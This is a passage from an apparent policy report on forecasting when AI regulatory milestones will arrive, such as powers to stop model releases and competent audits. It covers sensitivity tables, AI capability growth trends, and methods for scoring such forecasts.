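| The yearly chance is 2%, as in older industries | Power to stop | 2033 | 2061 |
| The yearly chance is 14%, as the expert panel implies | Power to stop | 2033 | 2031 |
| The EU counts | Power to stop | 2033 | Already reached in 2026 |
| The first audit comes two years later | Less harm | 2041 | 2043 |
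| An experiment gives an answer within five years | Less harm | 2041 | 2033 |
| Harm must stay down for ten years | Less harm | 2041 | 2051 |

Relying on the older industries instead of current forecasts and politics moves a date the most, by 28 years. Changing the definition, by counting the EU or requiring a federal law, has the next largest effect, at six or seven years. The choice of starting year mattered a lot in the simple forecasting argument, but it makes no difference here because the adjusted forecasts start from today.

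Forecasts of AI itself can be just as sensitive to method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to its model moved the median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years and changed its forecasters' views more than the new evidence did.

### Why competence is harder to date than a law

A law passes through public stages, usually has a starting date, and either is in force or isn't. The start date of the Illinois audits is public, for example, but there is no set date by which auditors will be able to tell that a developer is hiding a dangerous model. That ability depends on hiring, access and research, and observers may disagree about whether auditors have it.

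The European experts put more weight on enforcement than on the wording of the law. When asked what would keep AI regulation effective as technology changes, 67 per cent of them rated sufficient enforcement resources as very important. Only 33 per cent gave the same rating to a definition of AI broad enough to cover new techniques. Legislators can settle that definition when they write the law.

Testers' competence also depends on the models they have to judge. Steamboat traffic on America's western rivers took 35 years to grow 55-fold. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow as much in about 21 months. Traffic and task length measure different things, and neither measures danger directly, but a steamboat inspector who needed two years of training had far more time to catch up than an AI tester who needs the same training.

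By the end of 2028, that trend would produce models that complete tasks taking a person about two and a half years. If task length doubled every 7 months instead, those tasks would take a person about three months. The first Illinois auditors could therefore face very different jobs depending on which rate holds. A forecaster should give the year of a milestone and say what models are likely to be able to do by then. Forecasters also shouldn't measure time only in doublings, because legislatures, courts and training courses don't speed up when models do.

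### How to score such a forecast

Forecasters should first publish the exact wording of each milestone and name someone to settle disputes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a good model. It required both chambers to pass a bill with provisions that explicitly regulate AI, and the president to sign it or Congress to override a veto. The Initiative's staff would decide unclear cases. For a forecast about the power to stop releases, forecasters should state in advance whether an informal White House request counts and how the forecast will be resolved if a court later strikes down the power.

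The Brier score for a probability forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 10 per cent forecast for American licences scores 0.01, and a 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25.

Metaculus uses a different scale, on which a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and a certain, correct one scores 100. Its users gave a 30 per cent chance to an event that didn't happen and scored 48.5. Scoring above 0 is easy when the event is rare, so a forecast about regulators should also have to score higher than the historical rate would.

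The illustration gives a 34 per cent chance that the power to stop a release will exist by the end of 2030, while the older industries' rate of 2 per cent a year gives about 8 per cent. If the milestone is reached by then, the illustration scores 0.43 and the historical rate 0.85, where lower is better. If it isn't, they score 0.12 and 0.01. Scoring both shows whether the adjustments improved the forecast.

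One result could easily be luck, so a fairer test would use many countries and American states, with several deadlines for each. It would also have to allow for one federal law settling several questions at once. To measure competence, several people who don't work for the testers or the developers could score each body on the 0 to 3 scale every year, without seeing each other's scores. If they can't agree, nobody can say whether the forecast was right.
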